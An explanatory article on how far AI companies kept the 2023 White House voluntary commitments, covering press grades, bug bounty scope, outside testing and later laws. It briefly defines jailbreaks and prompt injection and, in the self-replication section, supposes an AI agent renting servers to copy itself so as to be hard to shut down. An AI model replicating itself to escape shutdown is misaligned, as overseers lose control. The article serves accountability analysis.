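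In early March 2025, a watchdog group called The Midas Project noticed that the White House commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's website. The timing looked bad because Trump had recently revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the removal "isn't a change in substance", that the company was working on a fix, and that it continued to follow the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The outlet noted that another Biden-era pledge, on sexual images made with AI, had stayed up, which is some evidence against a political motive for the removal.

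The page itself is consistent with Clark's explanation. In the version of 28 August 2025, Anthropic (2025) again listed the White House commitments in fourth place. The episode still shows a weakness of self-reporting, since a company can change the record of its own promises at any time. The public found out about this change because an outside group was watching.

By 23 July 2026, the date of a later version of Anthropic's page, laws had begun to cover some of the same areas as the voluntary commitments. Anthropic (2026) described a compliance framework, published in December 2025, that covers the protection of model weights and serves to meet SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Its section on watermarking had earlier discussed keeping up with the technology and now discussed preparing to meet legal deadlines. The company had also begun to publish risk reports every three to six months,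 with an overall judgement of how much risk its systems pose and some outside review. These reports are closer to evidence of effect than anything in the 2024 posts. Anthropic linked the reports to the G7 code and two Seoul pledges, but it still linked no section of the page to the 2023 White House commitments.

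## How did MIT Technology Review grade the companies?

The companies chose which topics and numbers to include in their own posts, so the posts were hard to compare. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review partly solved this problem by making the same request to all seven original signatories at the same time. In her feature of 22 July 2024, she went through the eight commitments in order, reported what the companies had told her about each, and ended each entry with a short verdict.

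### Six replies and three outside experts

Heikkilä asked the companies for details of their work so far. Six answered, and Inflection declined to comment. Two outside experts, Merve Hickok and Rishi Bommasani, read the replies at the magazine's request. Hickok is president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit research group, and lectures at the University of Michigan. Bommasani, of Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, studies AI companies' transparency about their models. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, commented on self-regulation and audits.

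The magazine reached its own verdicts, which were kinder than Hickok's. Hickok saw "some good practices towards their own products", but thought the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on good governance and the protection of rights. Hindi (2024), in *Hickok*, repeated that judgement for the University of Michigan. Both views can be right, because the magazine mostly measured the companies against their promises, while Hickok measured them against what the public needs.

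Heikkilä did not publish criteria for the grades. She quoted or paraphrased the companies' replies, which Wang and colleagues describe as "brief responses", but did not print them in full. Readers can't tell whether a sentence about Google or Meta is the company's whole answer on a commitment or the best part of a longer one, or what the companies left out. A few months later, the Brennan Center put similar questions to signatories and printed the replies it received, which were informative partly because of what they omitted.

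Each grade also covers the industry as a whole. Heikkilä named companies in the text but did not rank them, so a company that had done a lot on a commitment got the same grade as one that had done little.

| Commitment | Result | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Good | Independent researchers should get broader access to models |
| 2. Information sharing | More work needed | Unclear how much of it will change anything |
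| 3. Model weights | Good | Little agreement on the best way to protect them |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | More work needed | Bug bounties are not comprehensive enough |
| 5. Marking AI content | Good | Watermarks are experimental and unreliable |
| 6. Public reporting | More work needed | Too little about governance, training data, incidents and energy use |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Very good | Easy for rich laboratories to meet |
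| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Very good | No company has yet used AI to prevent cancer |

### Testing before release

All six companies that replied said they had people inside and outside the company red-team their models. OpenAI described a separate team that tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it can persuade people to do harm. Google said it had tested its Gemini model on elections, societal risks and national security. Meta had checked Llama 3 for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and child exploitation. Microsoft had worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to reduce abusive deepfakes from its image generator.

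The most specific example came from Anthropic. Before launching Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it had let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, test the model. It had also let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, look at how well the model could act on its own.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* confirms both parts of this. The British institute tested a "near-final" version and shared its results with its American counterpart, and METR did "an initial exploration" of abilities relevant to autonomy. Anthropic published no findings from either, only its own conclusion that the model stayed below the company's safety thresholds and did not pose a risk of catastrophic harm.

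Claude 3.5 was an unusually good example, and treating it as typical of the six would have been too optimistic. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called the handover "a rare move" and reported that the institute was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Hersey also reported that the institute would publish part of its results at some point. A fuller account appeared later in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, but it describes joint British and American tests of the upgraded model that Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, so it doesn't show what the institute found in June.

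It is unclear how thorough the June test was. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who gets only refusals may wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic wrote that in its own tests it had used "internal research techniques" to get past the refusals. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from that month, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman inferred that the British testers had been given only very shallow access, since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned deeper access. If so, they could have missed dangerous abilities that users, with far more time, would eventually find. Stein-Perlman may have been wrong, because he was relying on what Anthropic didn't say, but nothing the company published rules out his inference. The phrase "tested before launch" could describe either a quick look or a long, well-equipped investigation.

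Bommasani objected more generally that it was not enough for companies to report what they were doing. He thought they should also make clear that it was having the desired effect. For example, Amazon and Anthropic had told the magazine that they worked with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights the sexual abuse of children, to reduce the risks AI poses to child safety. Bommasani wanted to know how the measures they had taken lowered those risks.

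The same point applies to the Claude example. An outside test is an activity. It would be evidence of an effect if Anthropic or the institute had reported that the testers found a problem, Anthropic fixed it, and a second test had better results.

Hickok had reservations about who gets to test and wanted independent researchers to have broader access. A company that picks its own outside testers also decides how much they see and when. Even the best testing arrangement of 2024 remained optional. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

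### Sharing information

For commitment 2, Heikkilä's main evidence was that all six companies that replied belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta had joined in May 2024. Bommasani said that working through a nonprofit the companies themselves fund may not be in the spirit of the commitment, but that the forum could let competitors share safety information they otherwise would not. If the companies weren't going to be open with the public, he said, they might at least work out together how to reduce the risks.

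Heikkilä also reported that all seven signatories, including Inflection, belonged to a consortium set up around the US AI Safety Institute. All seven are on the list of founding members that NIST (2024) published in February, along with more than 200 others, including the New York Public Library, Visa and a seed company called Beck's Superior Hybrids. Such a broad membership may be useful for writing guidelines, but OpenAI is unlikely to use the consortium to tell Google that a new model has shown a dangerous ability, which is closer to what the companies promised in commitment 2. Wang and colleagues counted the consortium as a forum when they scored the companies, but gave no automatic credit for sharing information on risks there, because it wasn't clear that anyone did.

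The companies also pointed to work with academics and to guidance they had helped the Partnership on AI write. Heikkilä concluded that more work was needed, since it was hard to tell how much of this would lead to real change and how much was for show.

Heikkilä marked the companies down because joining the forum and the consortium might not achieve much. That is a sensible reading of the evidence, but it is a stricter test than she used for some of the other commitments. Anyone could confirm that the companies had joined both, and the commitment itself says that a company can meet part of it by joining such a body.

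### Protecting model weights

MIT Technology Review graded weight security "good", based on evidence that was much harder to check. Microsoft said it encrypted its weights and strictly controlled who could use them. Anthropic had published a description of its security practices within days of making the commitments, and said independent assessors checked whether its controls were adequate. Both answers directly address the theft of weights.

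Several of the other measures the companies cited don't protect model weights. Amazon described defences against data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data, and prompt injection, in which someone slips a model instructions that override its safeguards. Both are real threats, but neither gives an attacker the weights. Google cited an initiative for using AI to defend computer systems in general. OpenAI mentioned a grant programme that, by its own description, helps defenders use AI in cybersecurity.

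OpenAI's other item was a set of six new security measures it had announced in May 2024. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) is mostly a list of things the company would like to exist. It says that attaining the six measures "will require research, investment, and commitment", and it puts them under a heading about future capabilities. They are:

- hardware that keeps weights encrypted until they reach an approved chip;
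- stronger isolation of networks and of different customers' systems;
- better physical and operational security for data centres;
- security audits designed for AI;
- the use of AI to defend against attacks;
- backup layers of protection, with research into how all of these might fail.

The first of these would matter most for commitment 3. At present, a thief who breaks into a storage system may be able to copy usable weights. With the new hardware, the copied weights would be useless on any machine without the right chip and key. But OpenAI called this technology "nascent" and wrote that its success was "far from given". The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* likewise described the six measures as proposals.

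The six measures are poor evidence that OpenAI was guarding its weights well in July 2024, because they mainly show what the company thought was still missing. It may still have been guarding them well, since it was already doing some of what it listed, such as using its own models to sift through security data, and it described the conventional controls of the day as capable of "robust defenses".

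In the verdict, Heikkilä wrote that all of the companies said they had taken extra measures to protect their models, but that they did not agree on the best way to do it. She presumably meant the six companies that replied, since Inflection had not. With no common standard and no results from outside tests, the grade of "good" shows only that six companies reported making an effort. Wang and colleagues, who counted only what companies had published, later gave this commitment the lowest average score of the eight.

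### Outside reports and audits

On commitment 4, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had bug bounties that covered AI, and Anthropic and Amazon had website forms for researchers to report vulnerabilities. The bounties are some of the firmest evidence in the article because anyone can look up their rules. Heikkilä still decided that more work was needed. She thought bug bounties were too narrow and wanted to see examples of successful audits, which the European Union's AI Act was going to require of some companies.

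The companies might fairly have complained about that, because Commitment 4 mentions bounties, contests and prizes, but not audits. Based on that wording, at least five of the six had a good claim to a better grade than they got for model weights.

Heikkilä had a reason to bring in audits, though, because an auditor can check whether the company looked for the right faults, while a bug bounty rewards people for finding the kinds of faults the company has chosen. Nonnecke warned that good audits would take years to develop, because auditors would have to agree on how to assess a system's effects on people as well as its technical performance. She worried that the first companies to commission audits would set a poor precedent, for instance by having auditors examine some risks thoroughly and ignore others.

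Nonnecke told the magazine that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated," a remark that CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies’ self-regulation* repeats. A company decides which dangers to test for, what counts as a pass, and which results to publish. Even if each of those choices is reasonable, the company can end up with an exam it was always going to pass. Nonnecke wanted people to think carefully about whether the companies' checks on themselves were rigorous, though she did not accuse anyone of cheating. She thought that, without a comprehensive federal law, the best the United States could do was press the companies to follow through.

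More than two years later, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a new voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that each company would partner with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether its internal controls worked. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies have since agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for standards on the controls and for reviews by their boards. The accord is a practical test of Nonnecke's worry about precedents. If the standards leave each company to define its own controls, the auditors will still be judging it against criteria it wrote.

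### Marking AI-generated content

The magazine found plenty of activity on commitment 5. Google's watermarking tool, SynthID, by then worked on images, sound, video and text, going further than the commitment, which doesn't cover text. Meta had built one tool for marking images and another for speech. Amazon cited its Titan watermark. OpenAI marked the output of its voice model and had built software to recognise images made by its image generator, DALL-E 3.

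Heikkilä also counted every company except Inflection, Anthropic and Meta as part of the C2PA coalition. That leaves Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The coalition announces new members of its steering committee, so this claim can be checked company by company:

- **Google** joined on 8 February 2024, according to C2PA (2024).
- **OpenAI** joined on 7 May 2024. In the same announcement, C2PA (2024) listed Microsoft as already on the committee.
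- **Meta** joined on 5 September 2024, as C2PA (2024) announced, so Heikkilä was right to leave it out in July.
- **Amazon** joined on 12 September 2024, according to C2PA (2024), more than seven weeks after the article had counted it as a member.

The article's claim about Amazon was probably wrong. In the September announcement, the coalition said that Amazon had "joined the organization", and Amazon's Vasi Philomin called joining "another key step", suggesting that it was not already a member. Amazon may have told the magazine about a plan, or Heikkilä may have misread its answer. It is possible, but less likely, that Amazon was already a general member in July 2024. General membership is a tier below the committee, and C2PA reported in July 2026 that TikTok had moved up from it to the committee.

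There was a small practical difference. Amazon was to begin attaching C2PA records to Titan's images when it joined. In July, those images had a watermark that people could detect with Amazon's own tool, but not yet a record that other companies' software could read.

The dates also bear on Bommasani's doubt about whether the commitments had changed anything, which *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* had already raised in July 2023. Here, at least, Google and OpenAI both did something new within ten months of promising to help users recognise AI content. They joined a body that C2PA dates to February 2021, so they could have joined earlier. The commitments may have helped persuade them, but 2024 was also a year of major elections, with widespread worry about faked pictures, and that alone could explain the timing.

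Bommasani also thought the companies naturally preferred technical approaches to risk, and watermarking fits that preference. People want to know whether a picture came from a machine because they fear fraud, deception or humiliation. Whether a watermark reduces any of these depends on whether viewers check for it, and on whether someone who means harm can remove it or use a tool that never adds one. None of the companies' answers that Heikkilä reported addressed this. She concluded that watermarks were unreliable but better than nothing in an election year, and that the results were encouraging overall.

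### Public reporting

Most companies cited model cards for commitment 6. The cards varied in name and content. Heikkilä observed that the commitment allowed this because a company could meet it with a lot of openness or very little. Microsoft also published a report on how it builds and oversees its AI products.

The result was "more work needed". Hickok wanted companies to say more about their governance, financial ties to each other, training data sources, training methods, safety incidents and energy use. A public list of incidents would be particularly useful because it could show failures that no company would choose to put in a progress post.

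But little of this appears in commitment 6. As with audits, the magazine held the companies to a higher standard than they had agreed to. Grading them strictly on the promise would have meant checking whether each company had published a report for every important new model, and whether each report contained the items the White House listed. Heikkilä did not say how many companies had done this.

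### Research and social benefit

Both top grades went to promises to work toward a general goal. On societal risks, Anthropic listed research on deception, discrimination and attempts to get round safeguards. Google DeepMind had studied how people misuse generative AI, and Microsoft had pledged $20 million in computing credits for researchers. Heikkilä called the result very good but added that the commitment was easy for some of the richest AI laboratories in the world. She also noted critics' concern that safety research was drawing attention and money away from existing harms such as bias. That concern fits awkwardly with the commitment's headline, which names bias and discrimination.

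The examples for the commitment to help address society's greatest challenges included AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, and Microsoft's use of satellite images to help respond to wildfires in Maui. Some of this work was impressive, but much of it came from research programmes that had started well before July 2023, so it is better evidence of the companies' abilities than of the commitment's effect.

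### How much weight the grades can bear

The main problem with the grades is that Heikkilä applied different standards to different commitments. She judged information sharing by whether it would change anything. By that standard, she could hardly have called societal research very good on the basis of a list of papers and grants. She judged weight security by whether companies had taken steps, and bug bounties would have done well by the same test. The order of the results therefore doesn't show which promises the companies kept most faithfully.

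The three promises that require a company to open itself to outsiders, which are information sharing, outside reporting and public reporting, all did badly. Wang and colleagues summarised the article similarly, writing that it found more progress on technical measures and safety research than on the commitments that involve sharing and reporting. This may well be accurate. It fits Bommasani's remark about the companies' preference for technical fixes, and a company gives up less by building a watermark than by publishing its failures.

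Part of the pattern could come from the method, though. A review that relies on companies' own answers will tend to be hardest on commitments that leave public evidence. Outsiders can see and criticise a bug bounty's scope or a thin model card. They can't see inside a company's security arrangements, so Hickok and Bommasani had little to go on beyond the company's description when judging the protection of model weights.

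Heikkilä was honest about this, attributing most claims to the companies ("Microsoft says", "Meta says"), but the grades have no such attribution. A reader who skipped to the results would see "good" for weight security and could reasonably think somebody had inspected it. It is also unclear what the lowest possible grade was. The lowest she gave, "more work is needed", would be true of almost any company on almost any safety issue.

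A single grade for the industry hid less variation than one might expect among the six companies that replied, which later scored between about 67% and 83% on Wang and colleagues' scale of 0 to 100%. Inflection, which did not reply, scored about 37%. The article referred to "all" the companies without having answers from Inflection, which would probably have lowered the results.

Still, the companies revealed more when Heikkilä asked them than when they chose their own subjects. Amazon is the best example. Its progress update of 10 July did not mention model weights or outside reports of flaws, but it gave answers on both for an article published twelve days later. Its answer on weights did not address the issue, which was useful to know, and its answer on flaws described a reporting form that researchers could use. Heikkilä also got answers from Meta, which does not appear to have published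 its own anniversary post. Because rivals had answered the same request, readers could see that Amazon offered researchers a form while five others offered a bounty.

The article also included criticism, which the companies' posts did not. Reputable, named outside experts had read the companies' replies and could say that a list of activities did not satisfy them. Their comments are the most useful parts of the article, and their objections are a better guide than the grades printed beneath them.

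Wang and colleagues later found that their results "largely agree" with Heikkilä's. This lends some support to her overall picture, since they used published documents and fixed criteria. But the two reviews are not fully independent, because Bommasani, who had read the companies' replies for the magazine, was one of the four people who wrote the later study.

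## What did critics say was missing?

Heikkilä's outside experts had little evidence beyond what the companies had told the magazine. Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who had doubted the depth of the British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared the promises with what the companies had published. The comparison was for AI Lab Watch, a project that assesses AI developers' safety work. Lynette Bye used the findings in the Transformer article of 30 July 2024, which called the companies' record "patchy".

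Critics said companies had kept some of their promises poorly. They also said the promises left out several of the harms people worried about most, so a company could keep all eight without doing anything about those harms.

### Bug bounties without jailbreaks

Transformer reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks and other ways of getting a model to help with misuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, for instance so that it explains how to make a weapon. The companies' own rules largely confirm Transformer's report.

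OpenAI launched its bug bounty program in April 2023, three months before it made the commitments. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes the rules, under which issues with the content of prompts and responses were "strictly out of scope" unless they also affected the security of a service. A researcher could earn up to $20,000 for finding security holes, but nothing for showing that ChatGPT would tell people how to do something dangerous. OpenAI said safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and asked people to report them through a form.

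This argument has some merit, because a patch can usually close a security hole, while a company that blocks one wording of a jailbreak may find that another works just as well. But OpenAI must have wanted the reports, since it offered a form for them. It did not pay for them, even though commitment 4 was meant to give outsiders an incentive to report problems.

OpenAI also barred researchers from publishing the flaws they submitted. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told TechTarget that this was "shortsighted" because the public should hear about risks that a company chooses not to fix.

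Google (2023) published more detailed rules on 26 October and presented them as part of its work on the White House commitments. It would pay for reports of hidden instructions that change a victim's account, extraction of private training data, and theft of a confidential model's exact weights. It would not pay users for getting a product to produce forbidden content in their own sessions, which is what most jailbreaks do. Google had a separate channel for those reports.

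Microsoft set nearly the same limits. Its November 2024 rules offered $4,000 to $30,000 for serious flaws in its Copilot assistant, but generally nothing for attacks that "generate content that is shown only to the attacker". The rules' revision history goes back to the launch in October 2023 and shows no change to the exclusions, so they probably applied in July 2024 too.

These rules make sense for ordinary security, where the victim is usually another customer. Misuse is different because someone who wants a recipe for a poison only needs to see it on their own screen, and the victim may never have used the product.

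Meta's rules were less explicit. In 2024 it asked researchers to report "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, such as ways to extract training data, according to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). The post does not mention jailbreaks. Meta received nearly 10,000 reports across all its products that year and paid for almost 600. It said "several impactful reports" concerned its generative AI tools, so AI was probably a small part of the programme.

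Whether any of this broke commitment 4 depends on which of its two options a company chose. In the White House text, companies agree to reward people for disclosing "weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors", or to include AI systems in a bounty they already run. The first option clearly covers jailbreaks. Google took the second and kept the letter of its promise. OpenAI could say the same, since its bounty already covered ChatGPT, though it would then have met the commitment without changing anything. Transformer counted OpenAI's exclusion as a failure, but Stein-Perlman told the newsletter that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies".

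Companies have since closed part of the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten questions in a set on biology and chemistry safety. The target was precise and had a clear test of success, which weakens OpenAI's earlier argument that such problems don't fit a bounty. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems. It pays for attacks that hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time, but OpenAI still leaves jailbreaks to occasional private contests.

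Google has made less progress. It launched a dedicated AI bug bounty in October 2025 but kept jailbreaks out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. By then, bug hunters had earned just over $430,000 for reporting flaws in Google's AI products.

Adam Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several companies before release. Despite this work, FAR.AI found that developers disputed how serious flaws were and did not guarantee they would act on them.

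### Tests for self-replication

In commitment 1, the companies agreed to give significant attention to whether a model can copy itself. The worry is that an AI system able to set up working copies on other computers would be hard to shut down. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this.

A Meta spokesperson told the newsletter that the company did not test specifically for self-replication, but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, a possible precursor. Those tests cover only part of the risk. A model that can break into computers has more places to put a copy of itself, but an AI agent with access to money could rent a server instead.

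The substitute is weaker for Meta than it would be for most companies. A system built on a closed model would first have to steal its own weights, the step where hacking skill would matter most. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so a system built on Llama could download them.

Meta had a better defence in the scope clause, which limited the promise to models more powerful than the frontier of July 2023. Its models were arguably weaker than GPT-4 for most of the first year. The first that was clearly comparable, the largest version of Llama 3.1, came out only a week before Transformer's article. Microsoft might have argued that testing was OpenAI's job, since its most capable products ran mainly on OpenAI's models, but the article includes no response from Microsoft. The article's word "appear" also leaves open the possibility that a company ran tests without publishing them.

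### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Three people, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet the May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

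Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had "cut corners" on safety. Held said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments, and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A representative of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that a week had been enough, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach.

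OpenAI and its critics agreed on the main facts but disagreed about how much they mattered. OpenAI had prepared for the short week of testing by holding practice runs and lining up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. This fallback is the best point in its defence, because a bad result could have changed what the public got.

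But a week leaves little time to investigate an ambiguous result. OpenAI had also warned its Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the risk scores and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have limited time. The employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and it may well have deserved to. They objected to the habit of setting a date first, which would be much more dangerous with a model that should fail.

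OpenAI probably did not break commitment 1, which sets no minimum time for testing. In its progress update of 21 May, OpenAI wrote that it needed more time for safety testing before major launches. The update did not mention what the Post reported, that OpenAI had just hurried the tests for one such launch.

White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson told the Post that Biden expected the companies to meet their commitments. In her published remarks, she did not say whether OpenAI had done so. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the effects of data and AI, said outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were faithfully following their internal policies. The public learned about the rushed tests because employees talked to a reporter, and none of the eight commitments protects employees who talk to reporters.

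### Unpublished results and closed teams

Grant Fergusson, of the digital policy group EPIC, told Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings" of responsible AI with little follow-through. Even when a company claimed to have red-teamed its models thoroughly, Fergusson said, "we don't actually know the results of their red teaming" or exactly what the testers looked for.

This complaint has a firmer basis in the text than the one about jailbreaks. In commitment 6, the companies agreed to publish "the results of adversarial testing" for important new models within scope. The preamble to the White House text also lists publishing test results among the companies' duties. The main exception lets a company withhold information about dangerous abilities if disclosing it would be irresponsible. That could justify leaving out the details of a biological weapons test, but it would not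 justify withholding whether the model passed.

The text sets no deadline for these reports either. OpenAI gave a short summary of GPT-4o's risk scores at launch in May 2024 but did not publish the full report until 8 August, when people had been using the model for almost three months.

The companies also promised to empower trust and safety teams. David Evan Harris worked on such teams at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. In September 2024, he told a Senate subcommittee that trust and safety teams across the industry had "shrunk dramatically" over two years and that the teams he had worked on at Meta no longer existed (*Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, 2024). MIT Technology Review had given the companies a "very good" for the commitment that includes this promise, largely because of their research and grants.

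OpenAI's record on long-term safety research was similarly mixed. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment to prevent catastrophe from far more advanced AI. The Sun Journal article reported that both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024 and that the company moved the team's work to other groups. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The reorganisation alone shows little, since a company can dissolve a team and keep its people on the same problems, and OpenAI had also set up other safety teams. Leike's criticism is stronger evidence because he had helped run the team.

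### How a company could comply and do little

Overall, Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. On that view, much of the blame lies with the wording, which the White House and the companies had agreed on.

Outside testing is one example. The nonprofit evaluator METR had examined GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a May 2024 post by AI Lab Watch, METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since then. If so, it had less access in the ten months after the companies promised external red-teaming than in the months before. Anthropic let METR explore Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortly after the post.

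But the companies had promised only to draw on "independent domain experts". OpenAI met that promise with its 70 or more outside testers for GPT-4o, whether or not any organisation had systematically tested the model for dangerous abilities. Individual experts can find real problems, but an evaluator such as METR can also repeat the same tests on the next model and on a competitor's to show whether the danger is growing.

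In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*, Stein-Perlman described what better promises would look like. A company should announce a good safety measure and then demonstrate that it is carrying it out. It should often promise to take a specific action if a specific warning sign of danger appears. If a measure would be costly and ineffective for one company acting alone, the company should promise to adopt it once assured that its rivals will too.

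None of the eight White House commitments has this conditional form. Under a conditional version of commitment 1, a company might promise to delay release if a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Outsiders could check that much more easily than a promise of "significant attention", at least if the test results were public.

### Harms that the promises left out

Hindi reported that Merve Hickok, one of the two experts who had read the companies' replies for MIT Technology Review, wanted regulation to protect people's rights. The commitments would have been poorly suited to this because they cover what a company does before and around a release and contain almost nothing about what a person can do after being harmed. A company did not have to offer compensation, correct a false statement about someone or let anyone appeal against a decision made with AI.

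**Consumer protection.** Harris wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for their products. European governments have come closer to this than American ones. A revised EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product for which its maker can be liable, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission announced five cases, brought under its existing powers, over deceptive or unfair uses of AI. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". None of the five targeted a company that had made the White House commitments.

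**Sexual deepfakes.** Companies promised to help people recognise AI-generated images and, in general terms, to protect children. Neither promise does much for an adult whose face someone has put on a pornographic image, since the image humiliates its victim even if everyone knows it is fake. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent. Since May 2026 online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers people who publish the images and sites that host them, but it places no duty on the companies whose models made them.

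**Training data and copyright.** The commitments don't require companies to say what they trained their models on or whether they had permission to use it. Even Google's 2023 bounty rules exclude reports of apparently copyrighted output. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has partly filled this gap by requiring companies that release new general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the training material and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Novelists usually can't learn from such a summary whether a particular book is in the data.

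**Environmental impact.** The companies agreed in commitment 8 to use AI against climate change, but they promised nothing about the electricity their own systems use, which Hickok had wanted them to disclose. Under the AI Act, developers must record a model's known or estimated energy consumption in technical documentation that European regulators can request. The public has no right to see this documentation, so people still rely mainly on figures the companies volunteer.

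**Incidents.** Commitment 2 encourages companies to tell each other and governments about dangers, but it does not require them to report specific failures. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes it as the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of advanced AI. SB 53 also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, which might have helped the people who spoke about GPT-4o. The AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents for the most capable models. These reports go to officials, which only partly meets Hickok's wish for public disclosure.

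### Access for independent researchers

Companies chose the outsiders who tested their models in 2023 and 2024. A researcher without an invitation could use the public product, but tests for dangerous behaviour often look like misuse. Microsoft's bounty rules, for example, forbid researchers to use a service in ways that violate the service agreement, and Microsoft reserves the right to respond to anything on its networks that seems malicious. The company's safe harbour policy gives bounty hunters some legal protection, but only for work within the programme, which mostly excludes ordinary jailbreaks.

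Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for stronger legal and technical protection for outside evaluators, according to *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. In a talk titled *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, MIT doctoral student Shayne Longpre argued that even excellent internal teams cannot cover everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose system. Longpre proposed a shared system for disclosing flaws, with legal protection and payment for those who find them, as software security already has.

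### The missing enforcement

The lack of enforcement was obvious from the start. Five days after the first companies signed, Morar and Trivedi (2023), of the Washington think tank New America, published *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*. They praised the "reasonably detailed statements of intent" but asked for target dates, interim reports and independent audits. They did not think the lack of a law excused the companies, which could agree with outside groups on consequences for missing their own standards. They also noted that the commitments call for consulting civil society (advocates and academics) on safety standards only "as appropriate", and not at all under the heading of trust. They warned that without changes, the commitments could amount to "little more than a self-governance thought experiment".

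A year later, critics wanted to replace the promises more than repair them. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that society could not rely on voluntary testing indefinitely and that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth."

The advocacy group Center for AI Policy made the fullest version of this argument in the summer of 2024. On 1 August it published *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'* (2024), a reply to Amazon's opinion piece, in which Zapolsky had written that companies building or using AI "must commit to its responsible deployment". The group asked what exactly such a commitment consisted of. It welcomed Amazon's watermarks and model cards and agreed that Amazon's experts should help design safety standards. But it argued that shareholders reward executives for profits and not for keeping informal promises, so no company should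 be "the sole judge in its own case". It said outside evaluators should decide whether a company had met the standards, and the government should be able to make the company fix an unsafe system.

Harris made a related argument about competition: when one company restrains itself, a less careful rival takes its customers. Harris cited Facebook's 2018 decision to show fewer viral videos, which Harris said left an opening for TikTok. Ranking videos is very different from testing for biological weapons, but a company that delays a model for a month of extra testing faces the same competitive pressure, which a law that applied to all of its rivals would relieve.

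The Center for AI Policy put some hope in two bills, the VET AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee had approved the day before the Center published its article. Together the bills would have made objective evaluations available, as a step towards requiring large developers to use them. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

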